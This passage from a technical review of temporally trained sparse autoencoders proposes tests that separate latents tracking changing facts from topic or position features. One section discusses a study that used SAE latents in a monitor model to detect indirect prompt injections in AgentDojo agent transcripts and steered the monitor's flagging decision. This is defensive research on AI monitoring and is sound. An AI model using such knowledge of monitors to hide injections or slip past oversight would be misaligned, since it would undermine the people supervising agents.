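TFA can replace an old value with a new one, which the Persistent SAE cannot do. Suppose that one component of the hidden state is −1 while the key is in the kitchen (tokens 7 to 14) and +1 once it is in the attic (tokens 15 to 22). If attention at token 23 were spread equally over these 16 tokens, the prediction would be 0 and the novel code would have to supply the full +1. If 90% of the attention fell on the attic tokens, the prediction would be 0.8 and the novel code would supply only 0.2. The key's new location is novel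 when the key moves and can become predictable afterwards.

This works only if the current hidden state contains the location, or something related to it, that attention can match. Even then, the predicted code would contain the location along with topic, source, position and the component common to all hidden states, because TFA sorts information by whether earlier tokens contain it. A fact that has stopped changing is just as available from earlier tokens as a topic that never changed.

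### One code for a whole passage

The *chunk-level SAEs* that Wang and colleagues introduced in September 2026 give up on tracking each token. A chunk is a run of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens, and training uses pairs of adjacent chunks from the same document. The language model reads each chunk separately, with positions starting again from the beginning, so neither chunk's hidden states contain anything from the other. The SAE then receives the average hidden state of a chunk with $L$ tokens:

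$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} x_t$$

*Mean-Chunk* encodes $\mu_A$ and reconstructs it. *Cross-Chunk* encodes $\mu_A$ and tries to predict $\mu_B$, the average of the neighbouring chunk. If $g$ stands for the encoder and decoder together, the two reconstruction losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert g(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2\big]$$

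*Joint-Chunk* uses half of its dictionary to predict the neighbour and all of it to reconstruct the chunk. When Wang and colleagues gave the neighbour more weight, the share of the chunk's variance that was reconstructed fell from 93% to 90%, and prediction of the neighbour did not improve.

All versions have 65,536 latents and use an average of 128 per chunk. A chunk averages about 200 tokens, so a token-level SAE using 128 latents per token would have about 25,000 activations on the same text. A single word contributes little to the average, which discourages latents for individual words. Averaging also removes most positional information, since all chunks start from position one and differ only in length.

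Predicting the neighbour favours context features even more strongly than the T-SAE's contrastive loss does. The best prediction under squared error is the average of all the neighbours a passage might have, which depends only on what adjacent passages have in common. To measure how much they share, Wang and colleagues trained a dense network to make the same prediction. It explained 68% of the variance in the neighbour's average, even though the model read the two passages separately.

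Cross-Chunk also has to predict in both directions with the same encoder and decoder, and its input doesn't show which chunk came first. If one chunk says that a key is in the kitchen and the next says that it is in the attic, the SAE cannot learn that the first leads to the second. The model also reads each chunk separately, so its hidden states cannot carry information from one chunk to the next. If a break fell just after Mia had moved the key to the attic, the hidden states for the next chunk, about her lunch in the garden, would not contain the key's location, and no SAE could find it there.

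### What chunk-level latents detect

Wang and colleagues tested random latents from Mean-Chunk, as they did with the T-SAE, and found that 34.8% expressed a meaningful concept, twice the 17.2% for BatchTopK. The difference is far larger than sampling error, but each figure comes from one trained SAE, so the results don't measure variation between training runs.

A separate score measured how well a written explanation predicts which passages activate a latent. The explanations had to describe a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, and the instructions forbade looking for a word that triggers the latent. Most of these categories are context features. The score is a fair test of whether a passage-level latent can be described, but the categories don't clearly cover a latent for a particular fact.

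Cross-Chunk did best on tests whose answer was a property that stays constant throughout a document. When matching a passage to its partner, it ranked the right one in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the T-SAE. With Cross-Chunk, 70.6% of a scientific paper's nearest neighbours came from the same field, compared with 66.7% for BatchTopK and 66.6% for Mean-Chunk. Predicting a neighbouring chunk therefore helped to group papers by field, but averaging alone did not.

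The backtracking test described earlier is more relevant to state. Mean-Chunk's latent detected 66% of the passages without cue words, compared with under 5% for each token-level SAE, and largely ignored the passages with cue words but no reasoning. A language model wrote both sets of passages on the same topics, so neither topic nor the style of generated text is likely to explain the difference. However, the comparison used only one latent per SAE and 100 test passages, and the choice of cue words made the test harder for the two token-level SAEs.

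Backtracking is a change within a text, and a latent that detects it from meaning alone is an improvement. But the latent only indicates that a plan has changed somewhere in the passage. It does not identify the current plan, just as a latent for "someone moved a key" would not identify the room the key is now in.

### When the state changes inside a chunk

If one chunk covers tokens 7 to 22 of Mia's story, the eight values of −1 for the kitchen and the eight of +1 for the attic cancel out, as in the context averages described earlier. This component is then 0, the same as in a story with no key. If the two rooms have separate directions instead, both appear at half strength, so the code records that the key was in both rooms but not which room came last.

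Averaging does not always lose the order. A model might encode "she took it upstairs" in its hidden states as a separate fact, which would survive averaging. Whether a chunk's code contains the outcome of a change depends on whether the model represents that outcome in a form that does not rely on order. Wang and colleagues did not test facts that change within a chunk.

Smaller or overlapping chunks would help only partly. With a 32-token window that moves forward one token at a time, the key's component would rise gradually from −1 to +1 after the key moves, and would not pass zero until 16 tokens later. Related work that Wang and colleagues cite averages over a speaker's turn or reconstructs one step of reasoning at a time. These boundaries suit changing facts better than a fixed number of tokens, because a fact is more likely to stay the same within a single step than within an arbitrary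 stretch of 200 tokens.

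## Which measurements separate evolving state from context features?

Many of the labels in these experiments stay fixed within a text or change along with its characters and vocabulary, so they can't show whether a latent tracks a particular fact. The five tests below can come closer to showing this, and they need only the activations of a language model and its dictionary. No published study proposes them as a set, though several parts of the procedure come from the studies already described.

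The variance split is a sensible first test because it needs no labels and can rank every latent in a dictionary. The later tests need labelled or specially written texts, so they suit a shorter list of candidates. Each test should also be run on the full hidden state. If a probe can't decode the key's location from the hidden state at some token, failing to find it in the latents there is little evidence against the dictionary.

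### Splitting a latent's variance

Song and Zhong split hidden states into position, context and a residual. The same arithmetic works for the activation $a$ of a single latent at position $t$ of document $c$:

$$a_{c,t} = \mu + d_c + p_t + r_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $d_c$ the document part, $p_t$ the position part and $r_{c,t}$ the remainder. If all the documents have the same length, the variances of the three parts add up to the latent's total variance, so each part accounts for a percentage of that total.

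A large remainder is not enough to identify state, because a latent for a single word also has one. The difference is that a state's remainder stays correlated over many tokens. One number can capture both requirements:

$$E(\tau) = \frac{\langle r_{c,t}\, r_{c,t+\tau} \rangle}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}$$

Angle brackets denote an average over documents and positions. $E(\tau)$ is the remainder's share of the variance multiplied by the remainder's correlation with itself $\tau$ tokens later.

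This example uses four invented latents and documents of 256 tokens. The first three latents each combine a signal with independent noise at each token, and the noise makes up 20% of the variance. The first signal is constant within each document, the second depends only on position, and the third follows a two-valued state that flips with probability 0.02 at each token. The fourth latent responds to a single word and behaves like pure noise.

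| Latent | Document share | Position share | Remainder share | Correlation at lag 1 | Correlation at lag 16 | $E(16)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single word | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Only the state latent has a clearly positive $E(16)$. Its document share is 14% even though its value doesn't depend on the document, because by chance it spends more time at one value in some documents than in others. Subtracting the document's average also distorts correlations at long lags. At lag 64, the remainder's correlation is about −0.10, while the state itself is still slightly positively correlated. The lag should therefore be much shorter than the document.

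The split also suggests a correction to $R_j(\tau)$, the measure from Luo and colleagues that counts fixed differences between documents as persistence. Subtracting each component's document and position averages would remove those differences.

A change of subject within a document can make a context feature look like state in this test. Suppose a latent for music is at 1 for the first half of a conversation and at 0 for the second half, which is about tax. The document average is 0.5, and the remainder is +0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second, as it might be for a state. A topic latent that switches on only after the model has recognised the subject produces a similar but smaller remainder. State can also look like context: if a key stays in the attic for the whole document, a latent for its location adds only to the document share.

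In dictionaries with a memory, the memory itself adds correlation across tokens. In a Persistent SAE, a latent with $\lambda = 0.918$ would have memories correlated at 0.25 across 16 tokens even if its activations were unrelated, which is close to the state latent's 0.32. The split should therefore use the encoder's activations at each token instead of the memories. This isn't possible for TFA's predicted code, because the averaging happens inside its attention.

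### Moving a passage behind an unrelated prefix

Position shares are averages, but moving the text tests the effect of position directly. Putting a 100-token recipe before Mia's story moves the word "attic" from token 15 to token 115. A latent that follows the key should respond at "attic" in both versions. A latent for children's stories should also behave much the same in both once the story is under way. A latent that is active between positions 100 and 150 would be inactive at "attic" when the story stands alone and active there when it follows the recipe.

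The two runs can be compared by correlating the latent's activations twice, once matching tokens by their place in the story and once by their absolute position. A latent that tracks either topic or state should have a high correlation in the first comparison, so this test can rule out position latents but can't distinguish topic latents from state latents.

The prefix must be real text. In models such as Pythia and Gemma-2, attention depends on the distance between tokens, so adding 100 to every position number would leave the hidden states unchanged. Any information about absolute position has to come from the tokens before the passage, but the model may also carry forward some of their content. Comparing prefixes of the same length on different subjects measures the effect of content, and varying the length of one prefix measures the effect of distance. The run without the recipe should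 still start with a few neutral tokens, because the first token of a text often has unusually large activations.

Some position latents depend on a token's place within the passage, so adding a prefix doesn't change them. For example, Sun and colleagues found latents that track the distance from the last full stop or newline. Such a latent would also have a correlated remainder in the variance split, at least over a few tokens. Most of these latents could be caught by including the distance from the start of the sentence and of the paragraph in the split, alongside absolute position.

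### Timing the response at a boundary

The shuffled control of Luo and colleagues disrupts topic, source and state at once. Shuffling the sentences within a single document would be more informative because it changes the order of events but keeps the topic, source and words the same. A topic latent should persist about as well as before, while a latent for the key's location should follow the new order and represent the location given by the last relevant sentence.

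This works only if the language model reads the shuffled text. Lubana and colleagues instead reordered the hidden states within each text after the model had computed them from the original, which removes the order from the measurement without changing what the model read. Many documents contain few facts that change, so stories and instructions are better material for text shuffling than encyclopedia articles.

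Spliced text gives more control because the experimenter knows where each change occurs. Four kinds of boundary are enough to distinguish the main candidates.

| Boundary | Topic latent | Latent for one document | Latent for the key's location | Position latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New document, new subject | Changes | Changes | Changes | No response |
| New document, same subject | No response | Changes | Changes | No response |
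| Same story, new scene, key stays | No response | No response | No response | No response |
| Same story and scene, key moves | No response | No response | Changes | No response |

Experiments on temporally trained dictionaries mostly use the first kind. For the Persistent SAE, Luo and colleagues also compared the first kind with the second and found that groups of related latents followed the subject. The event boundaries in the stories that Lubana and colleagues used resemble the third kind, though some facts may also have changed at those boundaries. Only the last row would identify state, and none of these studies isolates it.

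How quickly a latent responds to a boundary can also help separate state from context. One way to measure this is to average the latent's activation over many boundaries and count the tokens until half of the eventual change has happened. A state latent should change within a token or two of the words that report the move, while a topic latent may change more gradually as evidence for the new subject builds up. A memory with $\lambda = 0.9$ takes about seven tokens to lose half of its old value, whatever the latent represents. The published results are too coarse to show these differences, because the first window Luo and colleagues measured after a switch covers 16 tokens.

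Two properties of spliced text can produce false responses. In the subject-probing experiment, Luo and colleagues joined segments of equal length, so the boundaries fell at regular positions, where a latent that tracks position might also happen to change. Varying the segment lengths solves this. A latent may also respond to the incoherence at the splice. Joining two distant parts of the same document controls for this, because the break is just as sudden but the subject and source are unchanged.

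### Probing for labels that change

A probe can test for state if its label changes within the document and then holds for a while, like the location of an object, the current speaker in a dialogue, or the nesting depth in a piece of code. It must be impossible for the probe to succeed without tracking those changes.

Suppose half of a collection consists of farm stories, in which a lost tool is in the barn at 90% of the tokens, and the other half consists of city stories, in which it is in the barn at 10% of them. A latent that recognises only the kind of story would let a probe predict the tool's location with 90% accuracy. To remove this shortcut, subtract each document's average from both the latents and the label:

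$$\tilde{f}_{c,t} = f_{c,t} - \bar{f}_c, \qquad \tilde{y}_{c,t} = y_{c,t} - \bar{y}_c$$

Then train the probe on some documents and score it on others:

$$R^2_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{c,t} \big(\tilde{y}_{c,t} - w \cdot \tilde{f}_{c,t}\big)^2}{\sum_{c,t} \tilde{y}_{c,t}^{\,2}}$$

Economists use the same subtraction in fixed-effects regression. It reduces a latent that is constant within each story to zero, so that latent scores zero, while one that follows the tool keeps its changes and can score well. Position needs the same treatment, because in many stories objects start in one place and finish in another. The average includes later tokens, so the score can be used to study latents after the fact but does not measure how well a live monitor would work.

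Probes must be tested on documents that are entirely absent from their training data. Otherwise, a probe trained on some tokens from a story can learn which label goes with that story and predict it for the remaining tokens. Luo and colleagues held out whole documents for their subject probes, but those probes predicted topic. Bhalla and colleagues' probes predicted category and question, and subtracting document averages would remove all variation in those labels.

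The score should also depend on how long ago the text reported the change. At the word "attic", any latent for attics is enough to answer correctly. Twenty tokens later, after Mia has eaten in the garden, a correct answer is much better evidence that the latents track state.

Bracket depth in code is unusually well suited to this check. In `f(a[g(x)])`, the depth rises to three and returns to zero, and no single token specifies the current depth. A latent that only counts opening brackets would still be at three when the expression ends. Indentation can reveal the depth, so the test code should have none. Writing style can similarly reveal the speaker label, since users and assistants write differently. A scripted dialogue in which both speakers write alike would reduce this problem.

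A failed probe doesn't prove that the state is absent. The hidden state may encode the fact in a different form from the label, as the Othello network did when it encoded pieces as "mine" and "yours". It may also use a separate latent for each kind of object, in which case a probe trained on stories about tools would not transfer to stories about letters.

### Changing the state and leaving the topic alone

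The most specific test compares texts that differ only in the fact. Replacing "attic" with "cellar" comes close, but it also changes the words, so a latent for attics would distinguish the two versions. Rearranging the same words avoids this. Consider four versions of one sentence:

| Version | Sentence | Key is in | First object named | Last place named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mia put the key in the attic and the lamp in the kitchen. | attic | key | kitchen |
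| B | Mia put the lamp in the attic and the key in the kitchen. | kitchen | lamp | kitchen |
| C | Mia put the lamp in the kitchen and the key in the attic. | attic | lamp | attic |
| D | Mia put the key in the kitchen and the lamp in the attic. | kitchen | key | attic |

All four have the same words, length and topic. Follow each with the same neutral sentence, such as "She ate in the garden", and measure the latent at every token of that sentence. The effect of the key's location $k$ tokens after the first sentence is

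$$\delta(k) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a_A(k) + a_C(k) - a_B(k) - a_D(k)\big)$$

A latent with activations of 3, 1, 3 and 1 in versions A to D has an effect of 2, which is the mean of A and C minus the mean of B and D. A latent for the last place named, with activations of 3, 3, 0 and 0, has an effect of zero. Similar comparisons measure the effects of the first object and the last place, so the design separates all three effects. Topic and position latents should show none of them.

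So far, the design tests only whether a latent retains a fact. Adding the sentence "Then she swapped them" to all four versions tests whether the latent also updates. The sentence mentions neither object nor place, but it reverses the answer. A latent that tracks where the key is should go from an effect of +2 to −2. One that stays at +2 records what the first sentence said, and one that falls to zero may have lost the fact.

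The language model must be able to solve the problem itself. This can be tested before any latents are, by checking whether the model prefers "attic" to "kitchen" after "The key is in the" in the versions where "attic" is correct. Small models may well fail after the swap, in which case missing latents would not be evidence about the dictionary. Kim and Schuster's results with boxes, described earlier, suggest that this failure is a concern for models without much training on code.

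At a 5% threshold, about 820 of 16,384 latents would appear to follow the key by chance even if none did. The remedy is to choose candidates on half of the stories and test them on the other half, with different names, objects and rooms. Requiring a consistent sign is too strict for the paired latents that Sun and colleagues interpreted as registers, because their meaning may vary from text to text. For those latents, the test should instead compare the size of the effect within each story with the size of the other two effects.

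The closest published comparison uses garden-path sentences from Lubana and colleagues. Some of their pairs meet the requirement for a minimal pair because a single comma changes the parse while the words stay the same, as in "The old train the young fight" and "The old train, the young fight". But they compared the codes of phrases within each sentence, not the codes of the two versions at the same later word.

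### Baselines that any result has to beat

A latent or probe can do well on these tests for uninteresting reasons, and four comparisons help to find them.

A simple baseline model predicts the label from counts of the words in the last 50 tokens. If it does as well as the latents, success on that label doesn't require following the order of events. A stricter version uses only the last place mentioned. In Mia's original story, that rule gives the key's location correctly at 14 of the 27 tokens after the story first states it, and fails from "garden" onwards. Test stories therefore need distracting places and long gaps. Word counts can't predict the label in the four-version design, because the counts are identical across versions.

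Every test of state should include, as a baseline, a moving average of an ordinary SAE's latents, which identified the subject better than the full Persistent SAE. The average should do well while a fact holds and badly just after it changes, because at $\lambda = 0.9$ the old value outweighs the new one for about six tokens. If a dictionary beats the average only on long stretches where the fact stays constant, a better-tuned average could supply most of that advantage.

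An untrained model is a useful control. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights get automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained transformers. This matters even more for persistence, because attention with random weights still mixes information from earlier tokens, so its output can vary slowly and differ between subjects that use different words. If a T-SAE trained on such a model produced equally smooth latents and similar clusters, those results would reflect the text and the training objective more than anything the language model had learned. An untrained model should fail the swap test, because it has not learned what "swapped" means.

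**Control labels.** A probe may learn an arbitrary rule from the training data instead of reading information that the representation makes easily available. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving each word type a random label and training the same probe to predict it. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

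One useful control for state assigns a random class to each place name and labels every token with the class of the last place named. If a probe learns these labels as easily as it learns the key's location, its accuracy is not evidence of special access to the key. Another control swaps the label sequences of two stories of equal length. The swapped labels persist as long and change as often as the originals, but they no longer match the events, so any remaining accuracy comes from position or from patterns common to all the stories.

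Neighbouring tokens are not independent observations. For example, if a sample has 20 tokens from each of 100 documents, and the correlation between tokens of the same document is 0.8, the 2,000 tokens carry about as much information as 123 independent ones. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole documents, because resampling individual tokens makes them far too narrow.

### Why smoothness, maps and descriptions leave the question open

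Smoothness scores favor context features over latents that track changing state. Suppose the hidden state changes by 30 at every step. On the largest-jump score from the T-SAE study, where lower is smoother, a topic latent that wavers between 3.0 and 2.7 scores 0.3/30 = 0.01. A latent that tracks whether the key is in the kitchen correctly drops from 3 to 0 when the key leaves, but its score is 3/30 = 0.10, ten times worse.

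Lubana and colleagues used a related measure called tortuosity, which is high when a path keeps turning. They traced conversations as paths on a two-dimensional map and measured a tortuosity of about 2 for TFA's predicted code, compared with 25 to 30 for its novel code and for ordinary SAEs. Averaging straightens most paths, so this difference can't count as evidence about the model without a comparison to a moving average of an ordinary SAE's code.

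Maps made with t-SNE have a similar bias. For a persistent code, the most similar points are often tokens from the same text, so they form a clump. If the tokens are coloured by a label that is constant within each text, every such clump will have a single colour. The subject maps from Luo and colleagues show 2,000 tokens but only 100 texts, so a few dozen clumps can look like a strong pattern. The slow latents' memories formed clearer groups than the hidden states they came from, as we'd expect if averaging removes the differences between individual words. Such maps would be more relevant to evolving state if each document's average were subtracted and the tokens were coloured by a fact that changes within the text, though they would still depend on the t-SNE settings.

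Automatic descriptions are based on examples that strongly activate a latent. For a latent that tracks the key's location, these might all be stories about keys and houses. A judge given the description "stories about household objects" could predict fairly well which texts activate the latent, so the description would score high even though it omits the key's location. Latents for "the key is in the attic" and "the key is in the kitchen" could receive the same description. Luo and colleagues, citing McCann (2026), note that distinct latents may receive similar descriptions.

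A high description score doesn't distinguish persistent latents from local ones either. In the examples from Luo and colleagues, a slow latent about the weather and a fast one for the word "white" both scored 1.00. Some descriptions contain almost no information. In the preference data Bhalla and colleagues analysed, the top-ranked latent's description was "varied text concepts". They also warn that writing and scoring descriptions are both noisy and depend on the judge.

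A latent's strongest examples also can't show how often it fails to activate when it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian et al., 2025) tested this by having language models write new texts similar to those examples and checking whether the latent was active on them. Many latents that seemed easy to interpret often failed to activate. This is a useful check on topic latents, but it could penalise a state latent unfairly. A new story about a key should activate the attic latent only if the key is in the attic, so the generated texts have to preserve the state as well as the subject.

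Descriptions of a latent are more useful when compared with each other. Researchers can write one description of the topic and another of the fact, then test which better predicts the latent's activity across the four versions of the sentence. The topic description predicts no difference between the versions, so they can reject it if the activity differs.

### What each test predicts and whether anyone has run it

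The last column covers the T-SAE, the Persistent SAE and TFA. Passing these tests would show that a latent follows a fact. Interventions are needed to find out whether the model uses the latent.

| Test | Prediction for a context feature | Prediction for evolving state | Run on temporally trained dictionaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance split | Large document or position share, with little correlation in the remainder | Large remainder that stays correlated over many tokens | No |
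| Unrelated prefix | Topic latents stay with the passage and position latents do not | Response stays with the passage | No |
| Sentences shuffled within a document | Topic latents persist as before | Values follow the new order of events | No |
| Spliced text | Responds to a new subject or document | Also responds when a fact changes within a scene | Partly: all three, for changes of subject |
| Probe with document averages removed | No better than position and control labels | Accurate long after the last update | Partly: subject probes on the T-SAE and Persistent SAE, without this correction |
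| Same words, different state | No difference between versions | Differs between versions and reverses after the swap | No; TFA has a related test on garden-path sentences |
| Bag of preceding words | Predicts the latent well | Fails when word order matters | No |
| Moving average of an ordinary SAE | Matches or beats the dictionary | Lags behind after each change | Partly: Persistent SAE, for subject only |
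| Untrained model | Similar persistence and clusters | Fails the swap test | No |
| Control labels | Little or no gap between real and control labels | Clear gap | No |

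## Does the model use what a persistent latent encodes?

A latent could pass every test in the previous section and still have no effect on what the model writes.

Suppose two entries of a hidden state, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both +1 when Mia's key is in the attic and −1 when it is in the kitchen, and the model computes its log-odds for "attic" over "kitchen" as $3x_1 + 0x_2$. A probe on either entry always identifies the key's location. Flipping $x_1$ from +1 to −1 moves the log-odds from +3 to −3, but flipping $x_2$ changes nothing because no later step uses it.

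Interventions can mislead too, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output. The change is good evidence that the model uses the latent only if the push is of a size the model might produce itself and the new output matches what the encoded fact implies. The Othello experiments described earlier met the second condition well, since each altered board implied particular legal moves.

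### Steering with a T-SAE

Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with 30 T-SAE latents. They encoded the hidden state, raised the activation of one latent, decoded the result and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. If $f'$ stands for the edited activations and $w_j$ for the direction of the chosen latent, the new hidden state is

$$x' = W_{\text{dec}} f' + b_{\text{dec}} + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (f'_j - f_j)\,w_j$$

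Everything except the chosen latent cancels, so the model receives its original hidden state plus a multiple of one direction. The experiment therefore tests the directions the T-SAE learned, and the smoothness of their activations matters only indirectly.

They tried nine steering strengths, from 10 to 15,000. Llama-3.3-70B graded each output from 0 to 3 on whether it contained the concept in the latent's description, and again on coherence. The T-SAE had a better trade-off between the two grades than either a Matryoshka SAE they trained themselves or the best one for the same model on Neuronpedia. They plot the averages but don't give the values.

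In one example, the model still wrote a plausible report about a 42-year-old smoker when steered strongly along a T-SAE latent for medical case reports. Steering it equally strongly along the Matryoshka SAE's latent for medical research produced a string of repeated digits. Bhalla and colleagues also report that T-SAE latents worked over a wider range of steering strengths.

Part of the T-SAE's advantage over the Neuronpedia SAE may come from the grading, because each output had to match its own latent's description and the Neuronpedia descriptions are narrower. For example, the T-SAE's "vaccines" latent is paired with a Neuronpedia latent about viruses, their genetic material and related laboratory processes. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It matters less in the comparison with their own Matryoshka SAE, whose corresponding latent is also described as "vaccines".

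The paper credits the improvement in steering to high-level latents. But at least seven of the steered latents, including "vaccines" and "smells and scents", have indices outside the high-level group, so the contrastive loss did not apply to them. Separate averages for the two groups would show whether that loss improved steering.

Most of the steered latents describe topics or kinds of text, such as court citations, patents, cryptography and music albums, so the steering result doesn't separate evolving state from context features. Pushing a topic direction at every token should produce coherent text on that topic, which is what earns high grades. The result does show that these directions influence what the model writes, but a model that uses topic to choose its words would behave this way.

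Bhalla and colleagues suggest that consistent latents steer well because steering keeps a latent active over a whole sequence, as it would be in ordinary text. That explanation is sensible for topics. But a latent for "the key is in the attic" should switch off when Mia moves the key, so keeping it active throughout would be unnatural. The grading also wouldn't show whether steering had changed where the model places the key, because a story full of keys and attics could score 3 either way.

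### Monitoring for prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The agent may act on them hundreds of tokens later. Luo and colleagues used this setting to test whether the Persistent SAE's slow latents retain a warning for that long.

The study used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out tasks while processing text that may contain an attack. The agent was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, working on banking, travel and office tasks. A separate model, Gemma-2-2B, processed the transcripts as a monitor, and the SAEs encoded its hidden states at layer 12.

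The data included only failed attacks, in which the agent did not complete the attacker's goal. A successful attack usually ends in something conspicuous, such as a money transfer, which a monitor could flag without detecting the injection. The comparison runs contained no injection.

Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the latents at the last token of the untrusted text, then applied it without retraining at points 50 to 350 tokens later. They plot the accuracies and the effects of the later intervention but don't report the numbers, so only the group sizes below are exact.

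| | Slow latents | Fast latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the group | 164 | 8,192 |
| Detection at the end of the untrusted text | Weaker | Among the strongest |
| Detection further on | Remains clearer | Falls towards chance |
| Number used in the intervention | 128 | 128 |
| Share of the group used | 78% | 1.6% |
| Effect on the monitor's answer | Largest, and the most consistently positive | Smaller |

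Whether a run has contained an injection resembles an evolving state more than a topic does, because the answer can change from no to yes partway through. But it can't change back, so a latent that detects past injections, like the latent for "this text has mentioned an attic", only has to retain a fact without ever replacing it.

If the slow latents resemble the published examples, whose half-lives are about eight tokens at most, the SAE's own memory can't account for a signal 350 tokens later. The signal would have to come mostly from latents becoming active again.

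Renewed activity could mean that the monitor's hidden states still contain information about the injection, or it could be a response to the later text. An agent that failed to complete an attack may still have begun to follow the injected instructions or told the user about them, and neither would happen in a run without an injection. The injected text also makes a run longer and can introduce a new subject. Because the monitor only reads transcripts, researchers could give runs with and without an injection the same ending and check whether the probe still distinguishes them. Luo and colleagues don't report this control, or a comparison with a moving average of an ordinary SAE's latents.

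### Changing the monitor's answer

To test whether this information affects the monitor's decision, Luo and colleagues added a question to each transcript, asking whether it should be flagged for prompt injection, and changed the hidden state at the question's last token. The direction of the change was

$$v = \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j\, w_j$$

where $\beta_j$ is the probe's weight for one unit of latent $j$'s activation, and $S$ contains the 128 latents with the largest weights, positive or negative. They scaled $v$ to 10% of the length of the hidden state, added it in one run and subtracted it in another. The effect is half the difference in the log-odds of "yes" over "no". If adding $v$ gives log-odds of 0.5 and subtracting it gives −0.3, for example, the effect is 0.4.

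The slow latents had the largest and most consistently positive effect at all distances up to 350 tokens. Directions from the standard SAEs had small or negative effects. So the slow latents' directions influence this decision.

The distances measure the amount of text between the injection and the question, but the intervention always takes place at the question itself. It could work equally well if the hidden state no longer contained any trace of the injection. The intervention shows that the model can use this direction when it answers, but not that it had retained anything along that direction.

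The push might also favour "yes" whatever the question, and the published experiment used only one wording. A simple check would be to ask whether the transcript is safe to approve, because a direction that represents injection should then favour "no".

The way the 128 latents are chosen also weakens the comparison between slow and fast latents. The probe works on standardised activations, so Luo and colleagues divide each weight by the latent's standard deviation. A weight of 0.2 becomes $\beta = 0.1$ for a latent whose standard deviation is 2, but $\beta = 10$ for one whose standard deviation is 0.02. The ranking can therefore favour latents that hardly vary. The slow group has only 164 members, so most of them must be chosen, but the fast group could fill all 128 places with latents that hardly vary. Choosing latents by their contribution to the probe's output would make the comparison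 fairer.

The intervention acts directly on Gemma's hidden state, so the SAE's memory cannot produce the effect. The other limit Luo and colleagues acknowledge is that Gemma is an outside monitor. Changing its answer does not show whether Llama, the agent, kept track of the injection or would have acted differently. This is a serious problem for using such latents to control an agent, but it matters less here because Gemma is also a language model and could have an evolving state of its own.

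More importantly, Gemma can attend to the injected text when it reaches the question, so it may never need the information that slow latents carry in between. Removing those latents' contributions from the hidden states between the injection and the question would test this. If the monitor's answer stayed the same, the monitor would not need those contributions to produce it.

### Latents in models trained to reason

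*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a T-SAE to compare training on easy, medium and hard math problems. RLVR is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. The researchers trained one T-SAE with 24,576 latents on a model that had finished training, then applied it unchanged to other models and earlier checkpoints.

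They chose latents by an existing measure called ReasonScore. For latent $i$, it is

$$\frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

where $\mu_i^{+}$ is the latent's average activation on a list of reasoning words and $\mu_i^{-}$ its average on all other tokens. $H_i$ is higher when the latent responds to many groups of reasoning words, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. The order of the tokens doesn't enter the formula, so a latent can score well by switching on briefly at the right words. The study therefore uses a T-SAE without selecting latents for persistence.

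The scores of 35 latents rose only with training on hard problems, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. The researchers conclude that hard problems recruit new reasoning-related latents while often suppressing existing ones. However, some of the latents strengthened by hard problems respond to letters that label points in geometry or to subscripts in mathematical notation, so they may reflect the subject or format of the problems more than a way of reasoning.

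The main analysis doesn't control for topic, length or position, and length can change greatly during training. In one run on a single flawed example, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46. Short answers contain fewer steps and a different mix of words, so a latent's score can change because the model is writing different text. Running every checkpoint on the same written solutions would remove this problem. The shared T-SAE is a second problem because it was fitted to a finished model and may represent early checkpoints less well. A latent could then seem to emerge during training because the model is becoming more like the one the T-SAE was trained on.

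The researchers also used the latents to guide training. They gave more weight to tokens that preceded large changes in the reasoning latents, and used the latents' activity as a substitute reward when all the answers to a problem were right or all were wrong. The resulting model averaged 38.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 36.7% for ordinary training on the full data. In a fuller set of results in the same paper, ordinary training averaged 37.6%, which reduces the gain to 0.8 points. On AIME-2024, where scores move in steps of one thirtieth, the gain is two more correct answers, which add 1.3 points to the five-benchmark average.

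Even a larger gain would not show that the model uses these latents to solve problems, because a signal can be useful for choosing which tokens to reinforce even if the model never uses it. The comparison also lacks a run guided by randomly chosen latents, and those might have helped in the same way.

### Editing one fact

A better experiment would change only the location of the key. In the story, Mia leaves the key and a lamp in the attic, the kitchen stays empty, and she eats in the garden. The experimenter would choose a latent that seems to follow the key and set it to the value it usually has when the key is in the kitchen, which keeps the edit within the latent's normal range. If separate latents represent the two rooms, the edit has to lower the attic latent and raise the kitchen latent.

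The result should then depend on what the latent encodes and whether the model uses it.

| The edited latent | "The key is in the …" | "The lamp is in the …" | After Mia carries the key to the other room | Topic and style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key's location, used by the model | Changes to kitchen | Stays attic | Changes from kitchen to attic | No change |
| Key's location, not used | Stays attic | Stays attic | Stays kitchen | No change |
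| Promotes the word "kitchen" | Moves towards kitchen | Moves towards kitchen | No move towards attic | Little change |
| Topic of the story | No consistent change | No consistent change | No consistent change | Changes |

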